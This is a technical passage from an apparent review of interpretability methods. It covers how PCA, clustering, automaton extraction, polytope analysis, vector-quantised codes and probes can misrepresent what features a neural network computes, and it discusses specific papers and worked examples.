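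The hard feature needed smaller shifts, as expected from its low variance. If it explains a tenth as much variance as the easy feature, its two mean hidden states are √10, or about 3.2, times closer together, so the shift between them is shorter. Although PCA would have discarded the hard feature's direction for its low variance, that direction completely controlled one of the network's two outputs.

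Conversely, much of the variance in the last hidden layer has no effect on the output. The layer has 64 units, but the two outputs depend only on two weighted sums of them, so all but two dimensions are irrelevant to behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) use this point to explain why ignoring variance would not solve the problem. An analysis that weighted every direction equally would mostly describe noise.

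The variance a feature explains does have some practical consequences. If a small shift can flip the hard label, a small accidental disturbance might too. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. The variance a feature explains can thus affect how much later classifiers rely on it, even if the original network uses both features equally.

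### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learns the features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the hard feature explained more variance at first. The easy feature soon overtook it, but the final gap was smaller than before.

The number of ways to compute a hard feature also matters. A network can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the two methods produce different intermediate results. These results vary with the hard feature's input bits but not necessarily with the feature itself. Suppose a unit holds the number of ones among the four bits, a natural first step towards deciding whether their sum is odd. This number has a variance of 1, but its mean is 2 whether the sum is odd or even, so the hard feature explains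 none of the unit's variance.

To include such intermediate results, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the regression with a separate predictor for each of the 16 patterns that four bits can form. The gap was still large in networks trained on both features simultaneously, but it disappeared in networks trained on the hard feature first. In some cases, the hard feature's inputs then explained slightly more variance than the easy feature. The two causes together account for the gap in these networks. But this regression requires knowing which inputs the hard feature depends on, and someone investigating an unfamiliar network would not know that.

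How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than the common ones of the same difficulty, although the networks computed all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues point out that common features in effect receive more training updates and so are learned earlier. Some of the difference is arithmetic, however, because a feature present in a fraction p of the inputs contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance, where d is again the distance between its two means. For the same d, this is 0.25d² for a common feature and 0.09d² for a rare one.

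Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers to read a string of letters and report eight of its features in sequence. Features reported earlier generally explained more variance in the last layer of the decoder, which produces the outputs. The order had little effect in the encoder, which reads the string. In transformers trained on simple English sentences, the identity of a noun explained more of the decoder's variance than whether the noun was singular or plural, probably because identity has more possible values. The networks needed all of these features, however much variance each explained, because they had to report every one.

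### Exceptions

The feature that is easiest to learn does not always explain the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance, as expected. In ResNets, whose residual connections add a block's input to its output, shape explained the most, even though these networks also learned colour first. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that residual connections may favour features that depend on a large area of the image. When they added two distractor objects to each image and reduced every feature to two classes, the ResNets favoured colour and texture instead.

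The other exception involves dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Without dropout, all the optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights) produced a large gap in favour of the easy feature. With moderate dropout, the gap remained for plain stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad, but Adam and several others ended with a slight advantage for the hard feature. This reversal appeared only at the very end of training, and the easy feature still dominated when the networks had reached 90 to 95% accuracy on the hard one. Dropout did not cause this reversal in transformers trained on letter strings.

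The 2025 paper states that the biases generally persist under dropout, which fairly summarises most of the experiments but omits this reversal. The exceptions make the problem worse for users of PCA, who could correct for the gap if easy features always explained ten times as much variance. But the size and direction of the gap depend on the architecture, the optimiser and the other objects in the image.

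### Comparing networks

Features with high variance can also make different networks look alike. Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by computing the distance between the hidden states for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlating the two lists of distances. Suppose there are four inputs, one for each combination of A and B. In the layer (5A, 0.5B), inputs that differ in A are about 10 apart, and inputs that differ only in B are 1 apart. This layer's distances have a correlation of 1.00, to two decimal places, with those of a layer that contains only A. Their correlation with those of a layer that contains only B is −0.50, although the original layer determines B exactly.

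Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that trained networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature had hidden states very similar to those of networks that computed only the easy one. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks that each computed two hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. They got similar results when they used the angles between hidden states instead of the distances.

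The 2020 experiments also included networks that did not need every feature. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, a probe could decode colour almost perfectly from the trained network but did considerably worse on shape, and in some layers worse than on an untrained network. In other cases, an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. A feature can therefore account for little of the variance because the network barely needs it, or because it is complex, rare or late in the output, and its share of the variance doesn't show which.

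Lampinen and colleagues direct their 2025 argument mainly at neuroscience, where researchers use the same methods on brain recordings and cannot choose the features in advance. They consider the objection that "bias" is the wrong word, since the differences in variance reflect real differences between the features and have real consequences. They have some sympathy with this, but reply that the investigator's conclusions are still biased, because the investigator studies the directions that are easiest to find and leaves the rest of the computation unexamined. The network does use the easy feature that PCA finds, so they don't conclude that PCA is useless.

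Lampinen and colleagues also doubt that interventions are a complete remedy. Investigators usually choose what to intervene on with the help of PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test a feature that these methods miss. A strong shift along one direction can also overwhelm a weaker cause, making the stronger one look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and looking for behaviour that the known features don't explain. This would work in the two-output network, because an investigator would notice that one output stays at chance when only the leading components are used. A full description of a language model's behaviour would be much harder to produce.

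The most extreme example from Lampinen and colleagues is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Each step produces an encrypted version of the correct intermediate result, so a system can compute reliably while its internal states look meaningless. Encryption with a fixed key does not reduce the mutual information between these states and their content, but neither PCA nor a linear probe would reveal that content. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which Lampinen and colleagues take as a hint that efficiency pushes learned networks towards simpler formats.

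### Simplified networks on harder data

Many researchers reduce a network to a few components, check that the simplified version gives the same answers as the original, and then interpret the simplified version. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the answers also match on data unlike the training data.

The networks were two-layer transformers trained on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. Each network had to predict which type of bracket closes next, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with an attention head, which computes a vector called a query for the current position and a vector called a key for each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes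 from that key's position.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries in the second layer by projecting them onto their leading singular vectors, which amounts to PCA without centring. They computed these vectors from 1,000 training strings. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose nesting patterns had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Replacing each key and query with the nearest k-means cluster centre also matched the original's predictions less well on unfamiliar patterns than on familiar ones.

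The original network was right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training. A simplified version with eight dimensions did worse, notably at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified vectors captured coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These properties may be enough for strings like those in training, while the original network relies on finer distinctions for more deeply nested ones.

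A different simplification produced the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues made the attention head take information only from the position with the best-matching key. This version behaved like the original except on the deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate, so an investigator who studied it would overestimate the original network's accuracy on those strings.

They found a similar gap in four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these networks on Java functions, simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original, counting only characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was lower for JavaScript, PHP and Go than for Java, though more deeply nested Java showed no clear gap. The largest gaps occurred when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in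 the function. For one head, reducing the keys and queries to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

The 2024 experiments suggest an explanation. Harder data may require features that explain little variance and so are lost when the later components are dropped. But the simplifications also depended on training data that contained no harder examples, so a direction that matters only for such examples was unlikely to be selected. Friedman and colleagues think that including harder examples might narrow some gaps, although weakly represented features could still be lost. Their experiments don't separate the two causes. In either case, a match on familiar data does not show that the simplified network computes its answers the same way as the original.

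### Patterns that PCA creates

PCA can also show structure that is not in the data. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that smooth data can have wave-shaped principal components even if nothing in the data oscillates. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording comment that this affects many neuroscience recordings, because smoothness over time and space is nearly universal.

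A small example shows how the waves arise. If we arrange eight independent random numbers of variance 1 in a ring and add to each the number on its right, the eight sums are slightly smoothed noise. Each sum has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with each of its two neighbours, because neighbouring sums share one of the original numbers. All other covariances are zero.

Now take a wave that fits a whole number of times around the ring, with the value cos(θt) at position t. Multiplying it by the covariance matrix gives, at position t,

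2 cos(θt) + cos(θ(t − 1)) + cos(θ(t + 1)) = (2 + 2 cos θ) cos(θt).

The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector and 2 + 2 cos θ is its eigenvalue. The constant pattern (θ = 0) has an eigenvalue of 4, the sine and cosine that go around the ring once have eigenvalues of 3.41 each, and the fastest wave has an eigenvalue of 0. The constant pattern and the two slowest waves together explain 68% of the variance, even though the data are only noise.

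The calculation works because the covariance of two positions depends only on the distance between them. Smoothing makes nearby positions similar, which gives slow waves the largest eigenvalues. Random shifts have the same effect on the covariance. Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 copies of one random signal, shifted each by a random amount, and obtained sine waves as principal components. A matrix whose entries depend only on the distance from the diagonal is called a Toeplitz matrix. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* attributes the loops in PCA plots of high-dimensional paths to their covariance matrices, which tend to be close to Toeplitz.

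The simplest such path is a random walk, in which each step is random and independent of the others. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that projecting a high-dimensional walk of n steps onto its k-th principal component gives a curve proportional to cos(πkt/n), where t is the step number. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched this formula closely. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2x = 2 cos²x − 1. Plotting other pairs gives looping Lissajous curves.

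The variance of a random walk along its k-th principal component is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the first component explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variance (a comment on *the purposeful drunkard* gives the same figure), and the second explains 15%. A random walk has no single dominant factor, so a first component that explains 60% of the variance does not by itself show that one exists. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) similarly warns economists that in drifting data without any common factors, a few components explain nearly all the variation, and the standard statistical criteria also indicate that a few factors exist.

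When an investigator plots the path of a network's hidden states over time, a smooth arc or loop may mean only that they drift gradually. It can also come from a real process whose turning points are meaningful, so the investigator needs further evidence, such as a comparison with a random walk of the same length. The clusters in the 2024 experiments are not artifacts of this kind, because the inputs were separate lists of random bits with no order in time.

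PCA invites such misreadings because it uses only the covariances of the data. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three sets of points that have identical principal components. The first is a single Gaussian cloud, which PCA describes fully. The second is several Gaussian clouds, and the third is a line drawing of a dinosaur.

### Components and single neurons in vision networks

Despite these problems, PCA has an advantage over studying a layer one neuron at a time. For any number k, the first k components explain at least as much variance as any k neurons, since each neuron is one possible direction. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) add that some neurons respond strongly to very different images, and that several neurons often fire together to represent one concept. They state their conclusion in the title of a later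 version, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*.

In the 2020 version, Dey and colleagues tested whether PCA can find the properties to which a group of neurons responds. They first built an artificial layer of 28 edge-detecting filters that differed in the frequency, angle and phase of the edges they preferred, so the properties PCA should find were known. To interpret a component, they chose points along it, generated an image that approximately reproduced the activations at each point, and looked at what changed from one image to the next. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis (ICA), which does not require perpendicular directions, recovered all three. Dey and colleagues suspect that PCA missed angle because its components must be perpendicular. Barez and colleagues likewise note that the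 features underlying a network's activations often correlate or overlap, which perpendicular components cannot reflect.

Dey and colleagues then examined the first two layers of InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs, using activations from a million images. Based on an earlier study of the individual neurons, they expected each layer's activations to vary with seven properties: the frequency, angle and phase of edges, and four colour contrasts. With 16 components, PCA found five of the seven in the first layer and six in the second, missing the contrast between green and red in both. ICA found all seven in both layers.

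PCA thus recovered most of the expected properties in a real network without labels. The test was lenient, however, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and judged the images themselves. They acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes an automated score, based on human judgements, that can rate neurons and directions from PCA or other methods on the same scale.

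Examining single neurons would not have solved the problem of the hard feature either. In the 2024 networks, most units in the last hidden layer responded to the easy feature, and even units with information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one.

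## Dividing activation space into regions

A direction in activation space suits a property that varies by degree, such as pitch. A category such as "vowel" or "red" may instead correspond to a region, so that a network recognises a vowel by moving its hidden state into that region. This idea goes back to the 1980s, when researchers began using cluster analysis to study hidden layers.

Hierarchical cluster analysis starts with one hidden state per input and joins the two closest. It then keeps joining the closest states or groups until one group is left, and the order of the joins forms a tree. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used it in 1987 on NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. According to Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), the hard "c" and "k" sounds ended up together, and the highest branches of the tree separated vowels from consonants.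 Elman later clustered the hidden states of a recurrent network that predicted the next word of simple sentences. The resulting tree separated nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate nouns.

The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of meaning on such results. In this theory, a hidden state's position in activation space determines its content, and states that are close together have similar meanings. Laakso and Cottrell think the theory has many strengths. For example, it would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they identify a word faster just after seeing a related one.

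### Comparing regions between networks

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that the theory gives no way to compare two minds. If a concept is a position in a space, two people can share it only if they share the space, which requires the dimensions of their spaces to mean the same thing. But whether two dimensions mean the same thing is the kind of question the theory was supposed to answer. The problem is easy to see in neural networks, since two networks may have different numbers of units, and unit 3 of one has no particular relation to unit 3 of the other.

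Laakso and Cottrell replied that comparing distances is enough, so the dimensions don't need to be matched. Their method is essentially the representational similarity analysis of the previous section, which correlates the distances between hidden states in one network with those in the other. Shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly enlarging either space leaves the correlation unchanged, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

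They tested this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different groups of networks received the samples in different encodings, like species with different sense organs. Three encodings described the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths, as decimal numbers, binary numbers or bell-shaped patterns of activity. The fourth gave only the sample's position in a list ordered by colour. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87, and correlations between networks with different intensity encodings were above 0.8.

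The decimal and bell-shaped inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other before any training, which makes the agreement across encodings less impressive. The list numbers are a better test because they were almost unrelated to the other inputs. Networks trained on them matched the others less well, and in a second experiment the correlation was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. The results for networks of different sizes are stronger. With decimal inputs and between 3 and 10 hidden units, the networks had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another but only 0.23 with their inputs.

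In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) answered that this method compares the wrong spaces. The axes of a neural space are units, while the axes of a semantic space are properties, such as the width of a nose in a space of faces. Even with a perfect method for matching neural states across brains, we would still need an argument that matching states have the same content.

A simple case supports them. If a network's five colour clusters are all equally far apart, swapping the red and blue clusters leaves every distance between clusters the same. Laakso and Cottrell can tell the clusters apart only because they label each hidden state with the input that caused it. Fodor and Lepore make a related point about Churchland's own account, arguing that if causal relations to the world give the axes their meaning, similar relations could give the concept "dog" its meaning directly,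 without using its position in the space. Laakso and Cottrell did show how to compare networks without matching their units, but their comparison relies on knowing the inputs.

*Representational similarity analysis* (2008) brought this kind of comparison to neuroscience, as a way to relate models to brain recordings without knowing which unit corresponds to which recording channel. The previous section showed that such comparisons mostly reflect the features with the highest variance, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that they can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. There are now many rival measures, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the situation hopeless.

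### Extracting a finite-state machine

A recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings of symbols allows a stricter test of a partition. A finite-state machine can also accept or reject strings, using a finite number of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and symbol. If each region of the network's activation space corresponds to one state, researchers can replace the network with the machine and check whether both accept the same strings.

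Giles and colleagues developed this approach in the 1990s. In Omlin and Giles's 1996 version, the investigator divides activation space into bins by cutting each unit's range into q equal intervals, and starts from the bin that contains the network's initial hidden state. The investigator then feeds the network each possible symbol, notes which bin the new hidden state falls in, and repeats this from every new bin. Each bin becomes a state of the machine, and the first hidden state to reach a bin determines its transitions.

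In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried this on networks that had learned languages that ten-state machines can recognize. Even with q = 2, the smallest network had 2⁵⁰ bins. The extractions were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds, often with more than 60,000 states. The extracted machines covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols, though they were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they did cover. Weiss and colleagues point out that this accuracy may mean little, because with so many bins each hidden state may have had its own bin.

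Weiss and colleagues applied k-means clustering, with up to 100 clusters, to networks that recognised strings of letters with balanced parentheses. The finite-state machines extracted this way came close to the correct language only up to a nesting depth of 3, and they also accepted some unbalanced strings. For a network that recognised simple email addresses, the extracted machine rejected every string.

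Both methods fix the partition before anyone knows which distinctions matter. Weiss and colleagues instead start with the whole space as a single region and split a region only when the network's behaviour requires it. Suppose a network accepts every string of 0s and 1s that does not contain 000. It accepts both 0 and 00, but adding another 0 to each gives 00, which it accepts, and 000, which it rejects. The hidden states after 0 and 00 therefore belong in different regions, however close together they are.

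To find such cases, Weiss and colleagues use L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. It builds a small machine from the network's classifications of strings it selects. They then explore this machine and the current partition in parallel. If two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the machine, some continuation must distinguish those states, and they run the network on both strings with that continuation added. If the network classifies either extended string differently from the machine, L\* corrects the machine. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and a classifier splits it around the conflicting hidden state.

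For each of seven standard test languages, the method recovered the correct machine in less than two seconds. It also found errors in networks that had seemed perfect. One network had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings of parentheses, but the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The email network had correctly classified 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet it accepted "25.net" as an address.

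This criterion ignores differences between hidden states that never affect the output, so it identifies the information the network uses rather than all the information its hidden states carry. However, it requires a network whose behaviour a small machine can describe. For the email network, the last complete machine had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The search also checks only some strings, so agreement between the machine and the partition doesn't prove that either matches the network on every string.

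### The regions a network creates itself

Many networks divide their activation space into regions without an investigator having to define them. Each rectified linear unit (ReLU) switches on or off at a flat boundary in the activation space of the previous layer.

The two-unit layer from the first section makes this concrete. Suppose its activations x₁ and x₂ feed two ReLUs, one computing max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 10) and the other max(0, x₁ − x₂). The first is on for large blocks and the second for blocks moving right, so the two boundaries put the four kinds of block into four regions. If the network outputs the sum of the two ReLUs, each region has its own linear formula:

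| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Kind of block | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Large, moving right | 2x₁ − 10 |
| On | Off | Large, moving left | x₁ + x₂ − 10 |
| Off | On | Small, moving right | x₁ − x₂ |
| Off | Off | Small, moving left | 0 |

With more layers, the boundaries of later units bend where they cross those of earlier ones. Each region is still a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves this by showing that each pattern of on and off units is equivalent to a set of linear inequalities.

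Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, propose these regions as a supplement to directions, because what a direction represents can change with distance from the origin. When they scaled up a hidden state from a photograph of a cougar, keeping its direction fixed, the network's answer changed to "cheetah". The answer would have stayed the same in a purely linear network, but in a ReLU network the longer vector can cross into another region.

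The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units, so there are far too many to examine one by one. Black and colleagues therefore label each polytope with a binary code that records which later units are on, and treat polytopes with similar codes as one larger region. Polytopes that share a side differ only in whether a single unit is on, so they usually transform their inputs in nearly the same way. When they clustered these codes for GPT-2 Small, Black and colleagues found groups with a recognisable meaning, such as "http" with "https" in an early layer and different terms for patients in medical trials in a later one. Clustering the activations directly gave similar groups.

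They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between inputs of different classes. To test this on the image classifier InceptionV1, they divided the number of units that differed between two images' codes by the distance between the images' hidden states. This density was higher for pairs of images from different classes than for pairs from the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear. It grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.

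Another prediction was that scaling a hidden state would change its class where boundaries are dense, but this mostly failed. The boundaries were densest between the hidden state and the origin, but many class changes happened further out, where there were few boundaries. Black and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 and InceptionV1 that kept a consistent meaning across many polytopes. They say they are not sure that polytopes are useful enough to justify the extra complexity.

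The table shows that polytopes can be both too coarse and too fine to serve as the network's categories, although their boundaries mark exactly where its formula may change. If the network catches a block whenever its output exceeds 8, the border between catching and not catching runs through the first region at x₁ = 9, so one polytope contains both decisions. If training sets the second ReLU's outgoing weight to zero, that ReLU's boundary still divides the space but no longer affects the output.

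### Learned codes and planning

A third kind of partition comes from training a separate network to compress hidden states. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used a vector-quantised autoencoder to study whether a language model prepares later words before it produces the next one. An encoder turns a set of hidden states into a short vector, the autoencoder replaces that vector with the nearest of K vectors stored in a codebook, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original hidden states from the stored vector alone. All hidden states with the same code, which is the number of the chosen vector, form a region. This resembles k-means, but the encoder can give the regions complicated shapes.

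Codes allow mutual information to be estimated by counting. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues reduced all of a model's hidden states for a prompt, except those of the last layer, to a single code out of 256. They reduced each last-layer state from which the model chooses a token to one of 64 codes, and counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. If the code for the prompt shares information with the code for a much later token, the model may have prepared that token in advance.

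The models, about the size of GPT-3 Small, learned two artificial tasks. In the first, they continued strings from an invented grammar, and the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the second, they read a shuffled list of a graph's connections and had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the prompt's code shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate node than with the choice of the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

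That is possible, but mutual information also depends on how much the codes vary. All values in an experiment are divided by the largest one, not by the entropy of each step's codes, so a step can score higher just because its codes vary more.

Each graph also contained a second correct path and at least one decoy that led nowhere. In the ordinary next-token model, the prompt's code had 7.6 times as much information about the unchosen correct path as about a decoy when the paths were short. The ratio was 1.45 on longer paths, which this model solved only 60% of the time. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the models retain information about alternative paths.

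This result depends on the compression. The prompt lists the connections of every path, and by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the full hidden states almost always determine the prompt. A perfect measurement on the uncompressed states should therefore recover nearly all the information about both paths and give a ratio close to 1. The ratio of 7.6 shows that the effects of correct paths on the hidden states are strong enough to remain after compression, while those of decoys mostly are not. This is evidence that the model treats the two kinds of path differently, but it doesn't show that the information about decoys is gone from the full hidden states.

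The information the compressor keeps depends on its training, which mainly rewards a small squared error, the same quantity that PCA and k-means minimise. Squared error does not measure relevance to planning, although Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe the lost detail as irrelevant to it, such as small shifts from normalisation. For the short paths, the compressor reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes, or at most 8 bits. The typical error was 0.75 times the length of the original vector, so the reconstruction was missing more than half of the hidden states by squared length. A plan that occupied only a few weak directions could easily have been lost.

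The method was tested on pairs of labels with known mutual information, where each label stood for hidden states from one or more random prompts. At every codebook size, the codes ranked the cases correctly by mutual information. These tests support comparisons between strong and weak relationships. But each label stood for whole prompts, so the tests don't show whether the codes would preserve a faint feature within a hidden state.

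The paper's calculations also contain two errors. Counting 256 × 64 combinations of codes in 100,000 samples biases the estimate upward by about 0.12 bits, which matters most for distant tokens, where the true value is small. The appendix gives this bias a minus sign, so its proposed correction would double the bias. The second error concerns a model trained on web text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues wanted to measure how much information about the next token the 15 positions before the last one add to what the last one provides. They subtracted the information in those 15 positions from the information in all 16, but this measures what the last position adds to the other 15. The low value they obtained therefore doesn't support their conclusion that most of the information comes from the last position.

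For comparison, they trained two-layer probes on the grammar task, using a larger model. A probe that predicted future tokens from the prompt's hidden states was clearly better than chance only for the next token. Another, which predicted future hidden states, had similar relative errors however far ahead it predicted. They call these results inconclusive. By the data-processing inequality, any information that the codes share must also exist in the hidden states, so the probes probably missed some of it. They did not try the probes on path-finding, where there was more evidence of planning.

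### Regions and directions in language models

Partitions based on distance favour the same high-variance features as PCA, but they need many more parts to separate the weak ones. Suppose a layer represents ten independent yes-or-no features strongly and an eleventh weakly, each along its own axis. PCA can show the eleventh feature with its eleventh component. K-means lowers its error most by splitting clusters by the strong features until each of their 1,024 combinations has its own cluster. Further clusters can then split these combinations by the weak feature, and splitting all of them takes 2,048 clusters in total.

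In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) avoid this drawback by combining the two approaches. They start from k-means centres and fit a bell-shaped distribution to the hidden states around each one, with ten directions for the main ways those states vary. This describes each hidden state as the centre of its region plus a displacement from that centre. They fitted up to 32,000 regions to 100 million hidden states from each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

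In Gemma, many regions contained a single word or pattern in different contexts, while in Llama most covered a broad theme such as films. Some concepts were spread over several neighbouring regions, such as separate ones for happiness and surprise within a larger area for emotions, so more regions did not simply give a more accurate map of the same concepts. Shafran and colleagues had a language model judge 670 regions, and 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Treating each region as a separate concept would overlook these connections.

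Shafran and colleagues then tested which parts of a hidden state control an answer. A learned mask selects the components that seem to hold a variable, and the score is how often changing those components changes the model's answer in the way the variable predicts. Three of the variables were facts about places, and the fourth was the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For Gemma, the percentages were:

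| Variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Regions with directions | Region centres only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70 | 72 | 86 | 86 |
| Language | 56 | 59 | 64 | 64 |
| Country | 53 | 56 | 60 | 59 |
| Position of answer | 78 | 65 | 80 | 39 |

The last column comes closest to comparing plain clustering with a sparse autoencoder. Region centres did better on all three facts about places but much worse on the position of the answer. This fits the argument about weak features. The correct option can be in any position whatever the question is about, so a partition would have to split every topic by position. The local directions can distinguish the positions without extra regions.

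The advantage over the other methods is less certain. In Llama, PCA scored 74% on the position of the answer, while the regions with directions scored 71%. Shafran and colleagues fitted their regions to the benchmark's own training examples but took the scores for sparse autoencoders from the benchmark's publication. If those autoencoders were trained on general text, the difference in training data may explain part of the gap.

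The two kinds of method overlap, since a sparse autoencoder that can use only one direction at a time sorts hidden states into groups. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a deliberately small sparse autoencoder as a method for clustering the sentences in a model's reasoning. The number of directions limits how many kinds of reasoning step it can find overall, and a second setting limits how many it can find in one sentence. With so few directions, it has to learn those that explain the most variance, so a rare or weakly represented kind of step may not have its own direction.

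## Probes and the information that can be read out

Unlike PCA and clustering, a probe starts from a chosen world variable E. Researchers often take its success at predicting E from a layer's hidden states as evidence that the layer represents E. But a powerful probe may do much of the computation itself, and researchers have disagreed about how much this should count against such probes.

### What a probe's loss guarantees

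Suppose a probe receives a hidden state m and gives each value e of the world variable the probability q(e|m). Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(E|M), and its training tries to make this number small. If p is the true distribution, then

cross-entropy − H(E|M) = average of log₂ [ p(E|M) / q(E|M) ].

The right-hand side is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(E|M), which gives

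I(E;M) = H(E) − H(E|M) ≥ H(E) − cross-entropy.

Take the unit from the first section that matches the block's drift 80% of the time. The drift has an entropy of 1 bit, and the true mutual information is 0.28 bits. Three probes all guess the drift that the unit indicates, but with different confidence:

| Probability given to the guess | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
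| 0.80 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 1.34 | −0.34 |

The three probes have the same accuracy, but only the one with the right confidence gives a bound equal to the true mutual information. The two overconfident probes give correct but weak bounds, and the last bound is useless because mutual information is never negative.

As with the neural estimators in the third section, the guarantee holds only for exact averages, so the researcher has to measure the loss on data that was not used to train the probe.

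### The case for the strongest probe

Many researchers preferred simple probes because they worried that a complex probe might learn the task itself rather than find structure in the hidden states. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that if the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, researchers should use the best-performing probe available, however complex, because a lower loss always gives a tighter bound. They saw no difference between learning the task and finding the information in the representation.

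They then showed that this makes probing look rather pointless. Their example is BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the whole sentence. They assume that no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector. The vectors then determine the sentence, and the sentence determines the vectors. Applying the data-processing inequality in both directions gives

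I(E; sentence) = I(E; BERT's vectors)

for every property E. The assumption is mild, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar statement for decoder-only models. With perfect probes, a researcher would learn how much a sentence reveals about its grammar, which is a fact about the language and not about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much information BERT's vectors add to the word alone. They represented the word alone with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep networks as probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. In English, parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the loss was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. Subtracting each loss from the entropy gives lower bounds of 3.38 and 3.22 bits on the information the vectors carry about part of speech, so the context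 seems to add only 0.16 bits.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated that BERT gave more information than fastText in five of the eleven languages they tested. In the other six the estimated gain was negative, down to −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. They explain that their probes could not learn this mapping from a limited number of examples. Even with the strongest probes they could train, the estimates therefore partly reflected how easy the information was to extract, and they end by urging others to define ease of extraction properly.

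### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared each probe's accuracy on a linguistic task with its accuracy on a task that has nothing to do with language. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

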